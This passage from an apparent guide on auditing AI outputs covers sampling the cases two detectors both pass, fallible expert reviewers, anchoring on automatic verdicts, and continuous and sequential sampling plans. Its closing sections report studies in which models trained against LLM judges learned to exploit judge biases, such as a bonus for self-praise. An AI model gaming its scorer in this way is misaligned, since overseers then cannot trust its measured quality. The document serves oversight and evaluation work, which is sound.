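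If the most suspicious tenth of both-pass cases contained 70% of the 68 shared misses, Neyman allocation would assign about a third of the readings to that tenth. In a sample of 6,680, experts would read about 24% of the suspicious cases and 5% of the others. Each failure they found would therefore represent about four shared misses in the suspicious group or 19 in the rest. This allocation would need 39% fewer readings than an equal-chance sample to reach the same precision.

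If the scores were useless and the shared misses were spread evenly, this allocation would need about 25% more readings than an equal-chance sample. The possible gain justifies that risk, but the risk is also a reason not to concentrate the readings much further. When both detectors lack the same information, such as a customer's account record, they may pass the resulting failures with complete confidence.

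Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, with a small constant added to the score to keep the chance above zero. In three policy areas, using the risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

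In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the riskiest items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few violations among low-scoring items then carry very large weight. Making the scores less accurate widened the interval by up to 63% but left the estimate unbiased.

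Weights can be large even in a modest audit. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) had a person check 103 of 4,879 documents that a language model had processed to hide people's race from prosecutors. Short documents had a 3.8% chance of selection and long ones 0.7%, so each short document in the sample stood for 26 and each long one for 140. The sample included only 25 long documents, so a mistake in any one of them would have moved the estimate considerably. *Active Measurement* retrains the AI model on each new set of human labels and uses its improved predictions to choose the next set, while keeping the estimate unbiased.

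### Can another model's judgement replace some of the reading?

AI judgements can also improve the estimate after the sample has been read. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), a language model rates every output and experts rate a random subset. The estimate combines the model's ratings of all outputs with a correction based on how they differ from the experts' ratings in the subset. Because the operator controls the random selection, the estimate is valid even if the model's ratings are poor.

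The number of expert ratings saved depends on R², the share of the variation in expert ratings that the model's ratings predict. If experts alone would need n* ratings, the combined method needs at least n*(1 − R²) expert ratings. For example, with n* = 200 and R² = 0.7, 2,000 model ratings reduce the number of expert ratings needed to 65, close to the minimum of 60.

This method saves almost no readings when estimating shared misses. Both detectors passed every case in the both-pass cell, so their verdicts can't help predict which of those cases are misses. The scores in the earlier example put 70% of shared misses in a tenth of the cases, but their R² is only 0.3% because nearly all the cases in that tenth are sound. Using those scores only to adjust the estimate saves less than 1% of the readings, compared with 39% for using them to choose which cases to read.

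Choi and colleagues tested a related approach, in which experts measure an AI judge's error rates and the operator uses those rates to correct the judge's verdicts. They compared it with having experts read a random sample of the outputs. The judge reduced the number of expert labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and audited model on text questions, and in none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many expert labels as having experts read a random sample.

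*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with a judge's verdicts and assumes that the judge's error rates lie within known limits. Those limits must hold for the particular cases being judged. In the earlier example with easy and hard failures, detector B misses 20% of all failures. A third detector with the same error rates would miss about 79% of the failures that A and B both miss, because nearly all of those are hard. An operator who assumed it would miss only about 20% of them would seriously underestimate the shared misses.

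*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the sequential test to choose the cheapest source of evidence at each step. The method can ask an AI judge about an item, ask a person, or ask the AI first and then a person if the AI's answer leaves enough doubt. It stops when the evidence is strong enough to decide between two failure rates. In numerical experiments, the largest savings were 36% to 39% compared with the cheaper of using only people or only AI.

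The method requires independent items and known error rates for the AI judge. When two detectors serve as the judge, those rates include the shared-miss rate, which is what the audit is meant to measure. Ham and colleagues also give a version that estimates the rates from a pilot sample judged by both AI and people. In the numerical example, a random pilot of 1,000 outputs would contain about ten failures and probably no shared misses, so the pilot would have to be very large.

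### Testing several settings

An operator may want to try several thresholds or pairs of detectors and keep the one that lets through the most outputs without review. Each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If ten unacceptable settings each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, correct for this. Experts judge the answers that each setting would release without review, and an exact binomial test compares the errors with a tolerance set in advance. The tests become stricter as the number of settings grows, which limits the chance of approving any bad one. The operator then picks the approved setting that releases the most answers.

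On questions about financial reports, with a tolerance of 5%, the method initially released only 2.5% of answers without review because it had too few expert labels to approve more. As labels accumulated, the share rose to 24%, and about 1.2% of the released answers contained errors.

Such a correction adds many cases to read when the tolerable rate is very low. A simple version divides the 5% risk equally among ten settings, giving each a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly. To rule out a shared-miss rate of 0.1%, each setting would then need a clean sample of about 5,300 both-pass cases instead of 2,995. Settings that pass many of the same cases could share some of the readings.

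## What if the expert reviewer is wrong too?

The sampling plans described so far treat the expert's verdict as the truth. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a Virginia dissertation, argues that this assumption simplifies the calculations but ignores considerable evidence that most inspection is error-prone. Inspection errors matter most among cases that both detectors pass, where failures are so rare that a careful expert's false alarms can outnumber real failures by about 15 to one.

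### The apparent failure rate

Let p be the true failure rate, mₑ the share of failures that the expert misses and fₑ the share of sound outputs that the expert wrongly calls failures. The expert reports a failure either by catching a real one, with probability p(1 − mₑ), or by raising a false alarm, with probability (1 − p)fₑ. The rate that the audit records is therefore:

apparent failure rate = p(1 − mₑ) + (1 − p)fₑ

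The apparent rate equals the true rate only when the two kinds of error cancel out, at p = fₑ / (fₑ + mₑ). The apparent rate is too high when p is below that value and too low when p is above it. This makes good and bad lots look more alike than they are and flattens the operating characteristic curve.

If an inspector misses 30% of failures and rejects 1% of sound items, lots with true failure rates of 1% and 5% appear to have rates of 1.7% and 4.5%. By the binomial formula, the textbook plan (n = 134, c = 3) then accepts the good lot 81% of the time instead of 95%, and the bad lot 15% of the time instead of 9%.

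Among cases that both detectors pass, nearly all the error in the measured failure rate comes from the expert's false alarms. In the numerical example with a correlation of 0.4, the true failure rate among these cases is 0.07%. If the expert misses 10% of failures and has a 1% false-alarm rate, the apparent rate is 1.06%. In a sample of 6,680, the expert would report about 71 failures, of which about four would be real. The plan allows three, so it would reject this lot, and would also reject a lot with no real failures.

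A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic. In the compiler-bug audit by Li and colleagues, two people judged 600 excluded records and initially disagreed on eight.

Subtracting the expected false alarms would work only if the operator knew their rate extremely precisely. With an apparent rate of 1.06%, an operator who believed the expert's false-alarm rate was 0.9% would estimate 174 shared misses instead of 68. One who believed it was 1.1% would get a negative number.

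A better remedy is to have a second expert judge every case that the first reports as a failure, and to count it only if both agree. If the two experts have the same error rates and err independently, the second would confirm about four real failures and fewer than one false alarm. The cost is about 71 extra readings, or 1% of the sample. The table shows how often the plan with n = 6,680 and c = 3 would accept three lots from the numerical example:

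| Who judges the sample | 20 shared misses | 68 shared misses | 92 shared misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A perfect expert | 94% | 29% | 11% |
| One fallible expert | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same expert, with reported failures confirmed by a second | 89% | 33% | 16% |

Independence matters as much for experts as it does for detectors. If the two experts' false alarms had a correlation of 0.4, they would agree on about 27 false alarms in the sample, and the plan would again reject almost every lot. The second expert shouldn't know the first one's verdict, and should also receive some cases that the first one passed, because an expert who receives only suspected failures can guess the verdict.

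### Several inspectors

Some manufacturers of aircraft parts and luxury goods have several people inspect the same sample. Maisano and colleagues worked out the operating characteristic curve for such plans. Each inspector has their own miss rate and false-alarm rate, and judges every sampled unit without knowing the others' verdicts. The inspectors can combine their verdicts on each unit and then apply the acceptance number, or each can decide on the whole lot and then they combine those decisions. The two methods gave similar curves.

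The voting rule made a large difference. A unit passes under the majority rule if more than half of the inspectors pass it, and under the unanimity rule only if they all do.

Maisano and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary fashion house that receives garments in lots of 15, samples three and accepts the lot if at most one is defective. Five inspectors of varying experience judge each sampled garment. In the middle of three scenarios, their false-alarm rates range from 6% to 30% and their miss rates from 5.5% to 44.5%. Combining those rates gives:

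| Verdict on a garment | Sound garment rejected | Defective garment passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| One inspector, on average | 19% | 23.5% |
| Majority of five | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Unanimity of five | 66% | 0.02% |

If the verdicts are combined garment by garment, the majority rule would accept a flawless lot 99.5% of the time, and the unanimity rule only 26% of the time. Maisano and colleagues found that the majority rule kept the curve close to a perfect inspector's unless error rates were extreme. They found unanimity tolerable only when error rates were low.

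Requiring every expert to pass an output would be the worst rule for a sample of both-pass cases, because it counts every expert's false alarms. Requiring a second expert to confirm each failure removes the false alarms that the two experts don't share. It also takes much less reviewing than a majority vote, which needs at least two people to read every case.

The model assumes that inspectors err independently. Maisano and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail even if the inspectors never talk to each other, for example if several tend to misjudge the same type of flaw. Experts who apply the same ambiguous guideline to a chatbot's replies could easily make the same mistakes, and adding more experts would then help much less than the table suggests.

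### Cancers that arbitrators overruled

Experts also make mistakes on the disagreements. In the numerical example, an expert with the same error rates would catch 148 of the 164 failures among the 4,995 disagreements and wrongly flag 48 sound outputs. The audit would report 196 failures, about a quarter of them false alarms, and the 16 missed failures would be released.

Long-term follow-up revealed some of the arbitrators' mistakes in the London mammogram study by Warren and colleagues. Working in pairs, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer whom it had rightly recalled. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 came to light before the next screening, and 52 were found at the next one. An audit that treated the arbitrators' decisions as final would have recorded all 93 as false alarms by the AI.

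The AI had not always seen the cancer, however. Specialists had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the women:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---:|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, along with other places | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong places | 36 |

In the last group, the arbitrators were right to reject the marks, even though the women had cancer. The 44 in the first two rows are more worrying, because the AI had marked the cancer and the arbitrators still dismissed it.

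The arbitrators said they were somewhat or very dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 overruled cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated with AI. False marks may have contributed, as the overruled cases averaged 1.27 each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Earlier mammograms were also available for 75% of the overruled cases, compared with 51% of all cases arbitrated with AI. Warren and colleagues suggest that the arbitrators may have seen no change since the earlier images, which they knew the AI did not analyse.

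The arbitrators were usually right to overrule the AI. They also overruled it on 2,307 healthy women, so only about one in 26 of these decisions was wrong. An operator could still learn a lot by following up a sample of cases where experts overrule a detector, particularly if the detector had identified a specific fault.

### Following the machine, or distrusting it

Reviewers who can see an automatic verdict may adopt it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 online workers labeled the themes in conversations about vaccination. Without assistance, the majority vote of five workers endorsed 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared.

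Scoring the model against the workers' labels then raised its F1 score from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers hadn't changed. F1 combines the share of correct labels the model found with the share of its labels that were correct. The task was subjective and the workers weren't experts, so the effect on specialists checking clear-cut failures is probably smaller.

Specialists can also be misled by an AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing bad advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts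 relied on the AI less.

Seeing the labels can also make a review superficial. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) audited software that labels the behaviour of AI agents, such as whether an agent double-checked a calculator's result. One reviewer examined 90 records with the automatic labels visible and, for 67 of them, confirmed all of a record's labels in a single step. The reviewer agreed with the double-checking label on 83% of the records where a comparison was possible. Two annotators who could not see the labels agreed with it on 78% and 68% of 40 other records.

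That comparison is weak evidence of anchoring, since the first reviewer had chosen which records to read and the other 40 were random. The question was also hard to answer. The two annotators agreed on 30 of the 40 records, but most agents had not double-checked anything, so chance alone would produce almost as much agreement. Both annotators matched the automatic label every time on whether the agent's final answer was correct, which is much easier to judge.

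Knowing that a verdict came from a machine can have the opposite effect. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. They were told which a random half of the time. Being told raised the share of cases in which they corrected a first reader's error from 13.6% to 19.1%. For first readings of equal quality, their odds of reaching the right decision were also about twice as high if the AI had made the reading.

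But the same radiologists dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a human had marked. They did this about equally often whether or not they knew the marks were the AI's, so labelling the source does not explain it. They also missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had left unmarked. Some of these were probably hard for anyone to see, so anchoring can't account for all 32. Nearly 40% of the women in the study had cancer, which may have made the radiologists more alert than they would be in ordinary screening.

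### Missing what rarely appears

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but they were no worse at telling targets from other items. Professionals such as radiologists showed the effect about as strongly as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated. Most of the experiments used target rates of 2% to 5%, far above the 0.07% among both-pass cases.

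If the expert misses 30% of failures, a clean sample is less reassuring. Finding no failures in 2,995 both-pass cases would rule out only rates above about 0.14%, instead of 0.1%, so the upper limit on shared misses would be 135 instead of 94. Restoring the original limit would take a sample of about 4,280 cases.

Reviewers can also make the opposite error and see failures that aren't there. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards answering "absent" in experiments that told them after every image whether they had been right. When people classify items one at a time without such feedback, they sometimes broaden their idea of what counts as a target as real ones become scarce. Judging a chatbot's replies is closer to classification than to searching an X-ray, and auditors seldom get immediate feedback. Their main problem with cases that both detectors passed could therefore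 be false alarms, which a second expert can catch.

### What an operator can change

Hiding the detectors' verdicts from the experts prevents them from following a detector or dismissing it out of distrust. But the experts also lose useful pointers, such as which sentence in a long reply a detector flagged. An operator can keep both benefits by having experts record a verdict first, then showing them the detectors' reasons and recording any change. That takes longer, but it also measures how often the detectors sway the experts, and in which direction. Some systems can't hide the verdicts without software changes. Warren and colleagues could not hide them because the AI's marks were on the images and the human readers' decisions were on the accompanying paperwork.

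Blinding reviewers may slow them down less than operators expect. Workers in the vaccination experiment took 54 seconds per passage without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, although the workers who saw suggestions also had to answer a question about them.

**Putting agreed cases in the same queue helps keep the review blind.** If the queue contains only disagreements, experts know that one of the detectors flagged each case, even when the verdicts are hidden. Mixing in the random sample of both-pass cases removes that clue. But failures make up only about 2% of the mixed queue, which is still rare enough for people to miss a larger share of them.

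Planting known failures can raise the rate further. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Mixing 50 extra displays, all containing a T, into 250 ordinary ones improved detection in the ordinary ones. When there were two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that was more common among the extras, so planted failures need to resemble the real ones. Airports already insert images of fictitious weapons into scans of passengers' bags, mainly to train and monitor staff.

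In the numerical example, the operator would have to plant about 700 failures to raise the failure rate to 10% in a queue of all the disagreements and 2,995 both-pass cases, which would add 9% to the reading. The operator could also use the planted failures to estimate the experts' miss rate, but must leave them out of the lot's results. Planting may be no better than a second reading, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

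A second reading is most valuable for cases that both detectors passed but the first expert marked as failures. Rereading the cases that the expert also passed would achieve little. In the sample of 6,680, an expert with a 10% miss rate overlooks an average of only 0.5 failures, and rereading all the cases the expert passed would produce about 66 new false alarms.

The best disagreements to send to a second expert are those that the more accurate detector flagged and the first expert dismissed. In the numerical example, there are about 1,900 of these, 40% of all the dismissed disagreements. The second expert would find about 12 of the 16 failures that the first missed, but would also raise about 19 false alarms, so a third person would have to settle the cases where the two experts disagree.

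**Experts should be allowed to say they are unsure.** In a study by Adeniji and colleagues, two annotators judged 60 events in which a calculator had given an agent a wrong result. One reached a definite verdict on 47 events and the other on 55. Forcing a verdict on the rest would have recorded uncertain cases as failures or successes. The operator should decide in advance how to count uncertain cases, for instance as failures until a second expert has ruled on them.

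The result is then less precise. If experts found four clear failures and 20 uncertain cases in the sample of 6,680, the estimate would range from 56 to 338 shared misses, before allowing for sampling error. Settling those 20 cases, perhaps by checking an account record or asking a more senior specialist, would narrow the range far more than reading another 20 outputs.

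## How should the audit change as the system and its checker change?

An operator should start a new lot whenever the system, its instructions, its users or either detector changes, because results from one set of conditions are weak evidence about another. Within a series of similar lots, experts can read more both-pass cases after finding failures and fewer after finding none. Developers can also cause a change by using the audit's results, and this kind is the hardest to notice. If they tune the system against a detector, a growing share of the remaining failures will be ones that the detector misses.

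### What counts as one lot

ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current international standard for lot-by-lot inspection, covers a series of lots from one producer using one production process. It treats each process separately. For a chatbot, a new model version or a rewritten system prompt is in effect a new process.

A hospital's AI can also become less accurate while its software stays the same. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, note that this can happen after a change of scanner or scanning protocol, or when a disease becomes more or less common. The 16 radiologists they interviewed usually monitored AI by comparing its results with written reports by hand, after the event. They recommend setting the frequency of checks for each use according to the risk to patients.

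To put this into practice, an operator can store the model version, prompt version, detector versions, detector thresholds and use case with every output. Outputs from the same week that match on all of these form a lot. If an update arrives midweek, the operator closes the current lot and opens a new one. Two versions running side by side have separate lots. The operator tracks the detectors too because a new threshold moves cases into or out of the both-pass cell, which changes the failure rate there.

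Small lots, however, require more expert reading in total, because a small lot needs almost as large a sample as a big one. Suppose the operator in the numerical example splits the week's roughly 94,000 both-pass cases equally among five use cases. To rule out a shared-miss rate of 0.1% in each, experts would have to read about 2,750 cases per use, or nearly 14,000 in all, instead of the 2,995 needed for a single lot. A reasonable compromise is to give the riskiest use its own lot and combine the others. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) allows inspectors to sample parts of a lot in proportion to their size, choosing at random within each part. This guarantees that every use appears in the sample, but the verdict still applies only to the combined lot.

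### Failures that arrive together

One broken account lookup can spoil every reply in a conversation. If experts read whole conversations, the tenth reply then adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models that classify text:

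design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of outputs per cluster and r is the correlation between outputs in the same cluster. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative. By the same arithmetic, the nine correlated judges counted as about two independent votes.

Suppose experts read 1,000 both-pass replies, made up of 100 conversations with ten replies each, and r is 0.1. For rare failures, this means that if one reply is a shared miss, any other reply in that conversation has about a 10% chance of being one too. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 1,000 replies are worth about 526 independent ones, and the margin of error is 38% wider. If the experts found no failures, they could rule out only rates above about 0.57%, instead of 0.3%. (For a clean sample this is the worst case, since the true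 loss depends on how the failures bunch together.)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a conversation counts as only one observation if its outputs are perfectly correlated, while each output counts separately if they are uncorrelated. Small samples need particular care. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating intervals for clustered questions, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters was reliable at every sample size.

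If experts want a verdict on only one lot, they can avoid the loss by reading individual replies drawn at random from the whole lot. Clustering still matters when they use the results to predict later lots. Suppose shared misses arise 20 at a time, each batch from a separate fault, and average 68 a week. The weekly count would then have a standard deviation of about 37, compared with 8 if each miss arose separately. It could rise from 20 one week to 120 the next without any change in the system. The operator should therefore record the cause of each failure that experts find, and count causes as well as failures.

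### A second sample only when the first is unclear

Double sampling reduces the reading in weeks when the answer is obvious. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an alternative to the textbook plan of 134 items from a lot of 1,000:

1. Inspect 88 items at random. Accept the lot if no more than one is defective, and reject it if four or more are.
2. If two or three are defective, inspect another 88. Accept the lot if the two samples contain no more than four defective items in total.

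The average sample number is the first sample plus the second multiplied by the chance of needing it:

average sample number = 88 + 88 × P(two or three defective items in the first sample)

For a lot with 1% defective items, that chance is 21%, so inspectors examine 106 items on average. The average rises to 131 at 3%, where the first sample is most often unclear, and falls to 113 at 5%. It is always below 134, and the risks are almost the same or slightly lower.

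In the numerical example, the plan for cases that both detectors pass uses a sample of 6,680 and allows three failures, which separates failure rates of 0.02% and 0.1%. The double plan separates rates of 1% and 5%, which are 50 times as high, so an equivalent double plan for both-pass cases needs samples 50 times as large. Experts would read 4,400 cases, then another 4,400 if they found two or three failures in the first sample. If the lot contained 20 shared misses, they would read about 5,400 cases on average, 19% fewer than the 6,680 in the original plan. If it contained 68, they would read about 6,300.

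The drawback is an unpredictable workload, since some weeks require 8,800 readings. Klie and colleagues describe a version that stops the second sample as soon as the failures exceed the limit. They advise always finishing the first sample, because it gives a rough estimate of the error rate. The second sample must come from the whole lot, not just from the days after the first.

### Tightening the plan after a bad week

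A single week's verdict ignores the weeks before it. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* describes a sampling scheme, which combines a normal, a tightened and a reduced plan with rules for moving between them. The Department of Defense's rules are:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two rejected lots among five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five accepted lots in a row |
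| Normal to reduced | Ten accepted lots in a row with few defects in their samples, and steady production |
| Reduced to normal | One rejected lot, or irregular production |
| Stop accepting lots by sampling | Five rejected lots during tightened inspection |

The ISO rules are similar, but inspectors may move to the reduced plan only when a running score reaches 30, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. Each good lot adds two or three points, and a lot that doesn't qualify resets the score to zero.

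A simpler scheme, quick switching, moves to the tightened plan after any rejection and back after any acceptance. If P_N and P_T are the chances that the normal and tightened plans accept a lot, the share of lots accepted in the long run is P_T / (1 − P_N + P_T). Suppose that both plans use 6,680 both-pass cases, and that the normal plan allows three failures and the tightened plan one:

| Shared misses every week | Lots accepted, normal plan only | Lots accepted, quick switching |
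|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 94% | 91% |
| 68 | 29% | 6% |
| 92 | 11% | 1% |

Quick switching makes persistent problems much harder to overlook, with no extra reading in the samples themselves.

The operator should switch sampling plans based only on failures in the random sample of cases that both detectors passed. Ten weeks with few disagreements would not justify reading fewer of those cases. After an update, the operator should return to at least the normal plan, because the existing record is for the old version. The 2026 ISO standard adds skip-lot inspection, in which a producer with a consistently good record can leave randomly chosen lots uninspected. This is risky for a system built on another company's model, which may change without notice. The military tables also do not cover acceptable defect rates below 0.01%.

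### Dodge's continuous plan

Many AI services release each output immediately, so there is no finished lot to hold back. Harold Dodge designed a plan for a similar problem, goods coming off a conveyor belt. Inspectors examine every item until they have seen i in a row without a defect. They then examine only a fraction f, and return to examining every item when they find a defect (*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans*, 1958).

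For both-pass cases, i might be 1,520 and f one in 20. If experts correct every failure they find and the failure rate is stable, this keeps the long-run failure rate among released both-pass cases at or below about 0.1%, however bad the system is. Experts would read more as quality falls, from about 6,400 cases a week with 20 shared misses to about 12,800 with 68.

Suppose an update raises the rate of shared misses to 1% while experts are reading one case in 20. On average, they would read their first failure after 2,000 both-pass outputs, and about 19 other failures would already have reached users. The experts would then have to read everything, and at a 1% failure rate they would almost never see 1,520 clean outputs in a row. Few operators could read 94,000 outputs a week, so most would have to withdraw or fix the update.

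*MIL-STD-1916*, a later US military standard, requires full inspection to restart, even if no defect has been found, whenever items no longer share a configuration and stable production conditions, or when production stops for more than three operating days. An AI operator can copy this by reading every both-pass case after an update until the first 1,520 are clean.

Under this plan, an expert with a 1% false-alarm rate would practically never pass 1,520 sound outputs in a row, so a second expert must confirm each failure before full reading resumes. *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* includes a milder variant that returns to full inspection only after a set number of defects, which would also reduce needless restarts.

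The plan's other weakness is that it assumes what engineers call statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant chance of a defect and independence between items. Updates can change the chance of a defect, and failures that cluster are not independent. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without control, but a higher one. Suppose a system produces only sound outputs while experts read everything, and only failures once they switch to sampling. In each cycle, 1,520 sound outputs would precede an average of 20 failures, of which experts would catch one. The released failure rate would be 1.2%, 12 times the limit under control.

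### Checking the results every day

Auditors who check daily and stop when the results seem decisive will make more errors than an ordinary significance test allows for. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that remain valid however often the auditor looks, and even if the auditor uses earlier results to choose what to examine next.

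The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, at each reading, bets that the system is worse than promised. The odds are fair, so if the promise is true, no betting strategy can make the stake grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm can therefore declare a problem as soon as the stake reaches 20.

Suppose an operator has promised that no sizeable group of cases passed by both detectors contains more than 0.1% failures. After an update, an auditor suspects that the failure rate is 1% among such replies about refunds in Portuguese, and checks them in random order. Each failure multiplies the auditor's stake by 0.01/0.001 = 10, and each sound reply multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. Two failures within the first 179 replies would take the stake past 20, so the auditor could stop and report a problem.

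Proving the opposite takes longer. If the auditor draws at random from all both-pass cases and bets that the rate is 0.02% rather than 0.1% or more, the stake reaches 20 after 3,743 clean readings. That is 25% more than the 2,995 needed in a fixed sample, because this method lets the auditor check the result at any time.

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators on 88% of items overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and needed fewer readings than an auditor who sampled all categories equally to show that the model was unreliable. In a separate simulation, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could find it in 15 to 25 readings.

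Such small numbers are possible because those errors were common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how little a clean result shows when failures are rare. Finding no failures in 520 independent trials lowers the odds that the failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 23%. Reviewing 520 both-pass cases after an update and finding no errors therefore provides hardly any reassurance.

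An adaptive search can't estimate the average failure rate, because the auditor deliberately looks for failures. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a system can pass because the search was weak. An operator who uses adaptive tests to find new problems still needs the random sample to judge the whole both-pass cell.

### What remains after tuning against a detector

Developers naturally use a detector's flags to improve the system. This removes failures that the detector can see. In the numerical example with a correlation of 0.4, suppose that tuning the system against detector A eliminates 90% of the failures that A flags and none that it misses. The operator then retrains both detectors on the reviewed disagreements, so that both now flag 90% of the failures that only one used to flag. Finally, developers tune the system against the new version of A, with the same success as before:

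| Stage | Both flag | Disagreements | Both pass | Shared misses as a share of all failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 768 | 164 | 68 | 7% |
| System tuned against A | 77 | 45 | 68 | 36% |
| Both detectors retrained | 117 | 5 | 68 | 36% |
| System tuned against A again | 12 | 3 | 68 | 82% |

The system now produces 83 failures instead of 1,000. But the same 68 failures still reach users because both detectors miss them, and reviewing disagreements now exposes hardly any of the remaining failures. In practice, some fixes would also remove shared misses. But an operator who retrains the detectors with every case they both passed labelled as sound would teach them to pass those 68 failures.

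Tuning can also create new failures that the detector accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to answer medical and science questions, with an LLM judge scoring each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, checked the judge's decisions. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Among criteria the judge newly credited, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

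A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced those shares to between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. For example, both accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion. This suggests that an operator who adds a second LLM judge may not get one with different blind spots.

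Even good judges missed some of the ways training made the answers worse. After the system was trained with the stronger judge, its answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. Models that graded by the criteria preferred these answers to the original system's, while models that judged overall quality without the criteria preferred the original answers. Two detectors using the same criteria would both miss this decline.

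The panel is only a set of language models, but a controlled experiment supports the main result. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves, and recorded the score with and without it. In six of eight settings, the trained model learned to exploit the bias, and the biased score rose while the clean one stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never learned to exploit it. The exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478 of training, so a short trial could miss it. A model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 for one trained without any bonus.

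Operators who don't train models face the same problem. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that developers can exploit a scorer's mistakes by revising prompts or choosing among several outputs, as well as by changing a model's weights. An operator who rewrites a chatbot's prompt until detector A flags fewer replies is therefore also tuning against A.

### Which signals to trust

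Falling disagreement is ambiguous by itself because it can mean that the system has improved, that the detectors raise fewer false alarms, or that they now miss the same failures, as happened when McDonnell and colleagues strengthened one of their network classifiers. A fall in A's own flags is no more informative once developers have tuned the system against A. A steady review load isn't reassuring either, since most of the cases reviewed are false alarms.

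Good results on reviewed cases can also mislead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that developers adjusted a judge until it matched human labels exactly on 80% of a set drawn from 15 directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched only 51.9%. Retrained detectors need testing on new cases, including some that both would have passed before retraining.

User complaints make falling disagreement easier to interpret. In the tuning example, if the operator blocks the cases both detectors flag and experts correct every failure among the disagreements, users see the same 68 failures at every stage. Complaints per 1,000 outputs would stay level while the failures that experts confirm fell from 164 to 3. That combination is a strong reason to suspect that both detectors are missing the same failures. Complaints alone are a poor measure, because users don't notice every failure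 and may complain about sound outputs.

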